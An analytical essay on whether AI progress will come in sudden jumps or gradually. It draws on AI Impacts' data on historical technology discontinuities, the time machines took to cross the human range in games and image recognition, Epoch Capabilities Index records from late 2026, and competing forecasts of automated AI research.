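A feature here is a good quality that falls well short of a product's whole purpose. People can get a very tall tower or a very large ship by spending more money and giving up other things. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the height of structures, and the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead in size compared with the Royal Navy's largest ships. Measures of how well a product does its job jumped less often, though AI Impacts had only six of them. Elo ratings and error rates resemble these measures, since playing well, for example, is most of what people want from a chess program.

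Many of the largest jumps came from a different kind of technology rather than a better version of the old one. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, sent messages across the ocean at a speed that would have taken another 2,085 years to reach on the trend set by ships.

Some new technologies also changed the pace of later progress. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet of 1956, and by 129 a year afterwards. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new compound appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. Both events were also discontinuities, equal to 19 and 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress also sped up after Monte Carlo tree search and AlexNet, but the jumps were much smaller.

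### How long machines took to cross the human range

According to the narrow-range argument, a machine should spend a long time below human level and then pass the best human soon after it passes a beginner. AI Impacts has dated these steps in several fields. AI Impacts concludes that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and better than the best player in 2017. The table also draws on AI Impacts' dates for chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) and the figure that AI Impacts (2020) gives for StarCraft, a strategy video game:

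| Field | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 4 years | About 38 years |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | No figure | About 20 years, to high professional level |
| Labeling photographs (ImageNet) | Over 14 years, to untrained human level | 3 years, to trained human level |

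In the three board games, machines spent far longer inside the human range than below it, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Image recognition fits the argument better, and it also fits Scott Alexander's suggestion that the human range is narrow in tasks that come naturally. But the two human levels on ImageNet come from two annotators who had practiced for different lengths of time. The gap between them is much smaller than the gap between a chess beginner and a world champion, so machines could be expected to cross it quickly.

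Defenders of the narrow-range argument can reply that years are a poor measure of distance, because progress depends on effort. Go was neglected until DeepMind put a large team on it. With more people and money, programs might have crossed the human range in less time, though the slow computers of the 1990s would still have limited them.

They can also point out that the last stretch, from strong amateur to champion, took much less time. In Go this is true, but mostly because there were few ranks left to gain. A 30-kyu beginner is about 39 ranks below a top professional. When Zen reached 6 dan in November 2013, programs had gained about 35 of those ranks in at least 26 years, or at most 1.3 ranks a year. They gained the last four by March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, at about 1.7 ranks a year. The pace increased, and increased further with later versions of AlphaGo, but not enough to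 explain the difference between 26 years and a little over two.

The final stretch took longer in chess. Programs reached master level in the early 1980s and overtook the world champion between 1997 and 2006, depending on the measure, so they needed 15 to 25 years to cover about a third of the range. Anyone who starts to worry only when programs play like strong amateurs may therefore have two years of warning or twenty.

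Slate Star Codex also considers that the range might be wide because people are so far ahead of other animals that even the differences among people are large. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters. A chimpanzee's is at most about 500, so the smallest brain in the sample was about as close in size to a chimpanzee's as to the largest. Brain size is only a rough guide to ability. But if the idea is right, steady progress in AI would take a long time to cross the human range in science or politics, as it did in chess. It would also mean that evolution increased intelligence enormously in a short time, so intelligence may be easy to scale up once a basic design exists.

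AI Impacts doubts that last step. Evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, not for skill at science, so it may not have favored a chimpanzee-sized brain that could do some science. An engineer aiming directly at such skills might find many useful intermediate stages. Much of people's success may also come from language and shared inventions, which let each person use what others have learned.

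### Should forecasters expect trends to break?

Yudkowsky thinks forecasters should take such jumps into account because, as he argued about AlphaGo, abilities can jump even when methods improve gradually. If they do, a forecaster who extrapolates from past trends will be wrong at the moments that matter most.

Christiano expects people to build a weaker version of each powerful system first, because if the powerful system would be worth a great deal, a slightly worse one would usually be worth something too. Change could still be fast. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Such growth would transform the world within a decade, even without a sudden jump.

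The cases mostly support Christiano's view that weaker systems come before a breakthrough. AlphaGo followed Zen, AlexNet followed networks that had won smaller contests, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed AI solutions to easier open problems. But they also support Yudkowsky's view that forecasters would still be surprised, because weaker versions such as Gobble and the first AlphaGo gave them little usable warning.

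Much of their disagreement depends on how neglected a problem is. Christiano's argument requires that many people already be working on the problem, which was true of chess but less so of Go or old ciphers. The largest AI companies now spend so much that an obvious way to improve general-purpose models is unlikely to go untried for long. However, these companies have unreleased models, so progress that looks gradual to their staff can reach the public in a few large steps.

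### Is AI different from other technologies?

Jumps are rare for technologies in general, and AI Impacts has examined whether they are more likely in AI. It finds none of the arguments for this convincing but considers the question open.

One argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence might rest on a single simple algorithm, so whoever found it would gain a great deal at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, but discontinuities are rare. Someone who makes this argument has to show that intelligence is simpler than most inventions and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The history of Go gives the argument only modest support. Tree search and self-play are simple ideas, but programs needed many other improvements to benefit from them.

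Another argument is that the first general AI might "start high", since any new invention takes the number of such inventions from zero to one. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as common and uninteresting. The first scooter of a new brand is an infinite jump in the number of those scooters, but it hardly changes how people get around. If a first instance mattered, some broader, older measure should jump with it. By this test, the first Millennium problem solved by AI was not obviously a jump, because scores on difficult mathematics tests had been rising quickly for two years.

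AlphaZero might be a counterexample, since one method mastered several games. AI Impacts had not investigated whether this was a discontinuity, or whether anyone had previously tried hard to build one program for several games. It says it would raise its estimate if there had been a substantial discontinuity in recent AI on a measure people had worked on. Among the Go programs, AlphaGo Master comes closest to such a discontinuity, but only if the highest estimates of its strength are right.

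The argument that has gained the most support since AI Impacts wrote is the feedback loop, in which AI improves the research that produces better AI. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common and very rarely go far or fast enough to dominate everything else, but it would change its mind if measurements suggested an unusually fast and lasting one. METR's assessment of Anthropic is early evidence of that kind, though it does not show that the loop will keep accelerating. Such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, but that difference might not matter to people outside the company.

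### One working path is enough

Gwern also argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists often imagine one way of building a technology, find a step that looks very difficult, and conclude that the technology will not arrive, even though engineers need only one way that works. Critics of early aviation could rightly have said that balloons and propellers would never reproduce the flight of birds, but people used them to fly.

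Suppose a technology requires four steps and a critic gives each a 50% chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But if engineers have three independent ways to complete each step, each with a 50% chance of working, then each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the chance that all four succeed is 0.875⁴, or about 59%.

The calculation is too optimistic if the alternatives fail for the same reason. In the 1990s, for example, a lack of computing power would have held back several neural network designs. Gwern also accepts that pessimism is justified in some cases, such as when a law of physics rules out the goal or a step has only one plausible solution.

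This reasoning is about whether a technology will arrive, and it gives little reason to expect it to arrive suddenly. A field with many open paths can switch when one is blocked, as computer makers did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. Gwern notes that a long exponential trend may consist of many S-shaped curves, one for each method. Computer Go seems to fit this pattern, since programmers exhausted one approach and moved to another while progress averaged about one rank a year over 20 years. The argument is therefore strongest against predictions that AI will stall because its present methods have a known weakness.

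### Has the Epoch Capabilities Index left its trend?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, giving a rough trend for AI in general. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record on release. Among models without reasoning training, the record rose by about 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, it has risen by 14 points a year. Those first models also brought a small jump of nearly 5 points, measured as the gap between the two lines at that date, which equals about nine months of progress at the older rate.

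On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to the November 11 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The line fitted in September gave 168 for that date, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for the next record. The new score was at the top of that range and 6 points above the line, or five months early. It beat the previous record of 169 by 5 points, which equals about four months of progress. The discontinuity is less than four months after subtracting the time since that record.

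OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, so the high score is less likely to be a fluke of one model. The index may have begun to depart from its trend, but two models released about a week apart aren't enough to establish a new one.

The gradual change since 2024 matters much more than this last step. If the record had kept rising at the older rate, it would have been about 146 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 was 28 points above that, more than four years ahead of the older trend, and this lead built up over about a dozen record-setting models.

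On this index, a ten-year discontinuity would require a single model to beat the previous record by 140 points. The weakest model on Epoch AI's list, a small one from 2023, scored 54, only 120 points below Fable 5.2. The AI record can therefore pass everything people are prepared for without coming near a ten-year jump.

### Forecasts from November 2026

Some forecasters, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, changed their minds as they watched AI solve famous problems in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He then expects automated research to produce so much progress in a single year that AI will be at least as good as the best experts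 in every field by 2030.

This forecast depends on two separate inferences, from mathematics to AI research and from AI research to every other field. Success in mathematics is not direct evidence for either, though it weakens the claim that AI can only repeat what people already know.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it naive to look at a model like GPT-6 and conclude that it can do all white-collar work. He has argued for a year and a half that models' weak ability to learn on the job limits their productivity, and his forecast depends on automated researchers fixing this weakness.

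Two other researchers debated the question on Patel's podcast on November 27. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports their estimates of the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop in AI research. Ege Erdil, who had measured algorithmic progress in computer vision, gave about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo is also a main author of AI Impacts' survey, so someone can know that jumps are rare and still expect extremely fast progress.

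Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's predictions for 2027 are easier to check: AI that can beat any game on the video game store Steam, and AI that can control robots to fold laundry at about human speed. Both debaters thought even the lower probability was high enough to require serious planning.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. But they think the timing of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on those abilities. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and its results on open-ended tasks.

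Kapoor and his co-authors could be right about AI's effects even if Patel is right about its abilities, because the effects can lag behind the abilities. In radiology, for example, employment kept growing after programs began to match radiologists on some tests. The two sides disagree more directly about whether skill at tasks with checkable results will spread to other tasks.

A small test by Epoch AI favors Kapoor and his co-authors for now. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the organization's standard for its employees. The tasks came from only one employer, and models a year later may do much better. But a record score on a general index does not yet mean that a model can do an ordinary research job.

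### What other work lacks

Games and mathematics have three features that help machines to learn. A program can check results cheaply, practice almost without limit, and aim for a clear score. Other work has these features to different degrees:

| Work | Checking a result | Getting more practice |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The rules determine the winner | The program plays itself |
| Mathematical proofs | Lean checks every step | The model makes many attempts at many problems |
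| Labeling photographs | A person's label, which may be wrong | People have to label more photographs |
| Finding cancer on mammograms | Further tests, and up to two years of waiting for missed cancers | Hospitals have to collect more cases |
| Managing a company | Profits or losses that may have many causes | Each decision happens only once |

AlphaGo Zero's larger network learned from about eight finished games per second for 40 days. No hospital can supply results at that rate, and a manager may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. Accurate simulations can help, but someone has to know the field well enough to build them.

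Recent progress has followed this division. In Epoch AI's April 2026 study, progress sped up on three of four measures. Those three cover mainly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth, WeirdML, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it did not speed up, perhaps because developers had not trained models for such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed a change.

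A field can benefit without having all three features. Neural networks learned to label photographs from human examples, and general-purpose models have solved historical ciphers, which few people would have trained a model to do. Skills transfer between fields, though nobody has measured well how far. But the famous cases are a biased sample in the same way as AI Impacts' technologies. People remember chess, Go and mathematics because machines succeeded there, and tend to leave out fields where progress was slower, such as self-driving cars.

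Patel's forecast depends on AI research being more like mathematics than like managing a company. Part of AI research does resemble mathematics. A researcher can train a small model in minutes or hours and get a clear score, so an AI system can try many ideas and keep the best. But results from small models can mislead, because some of the most valuable algorithms show their full advantage only at large scale. Testing an idea at that scale may take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so even an automated researcher gets little practice at it.
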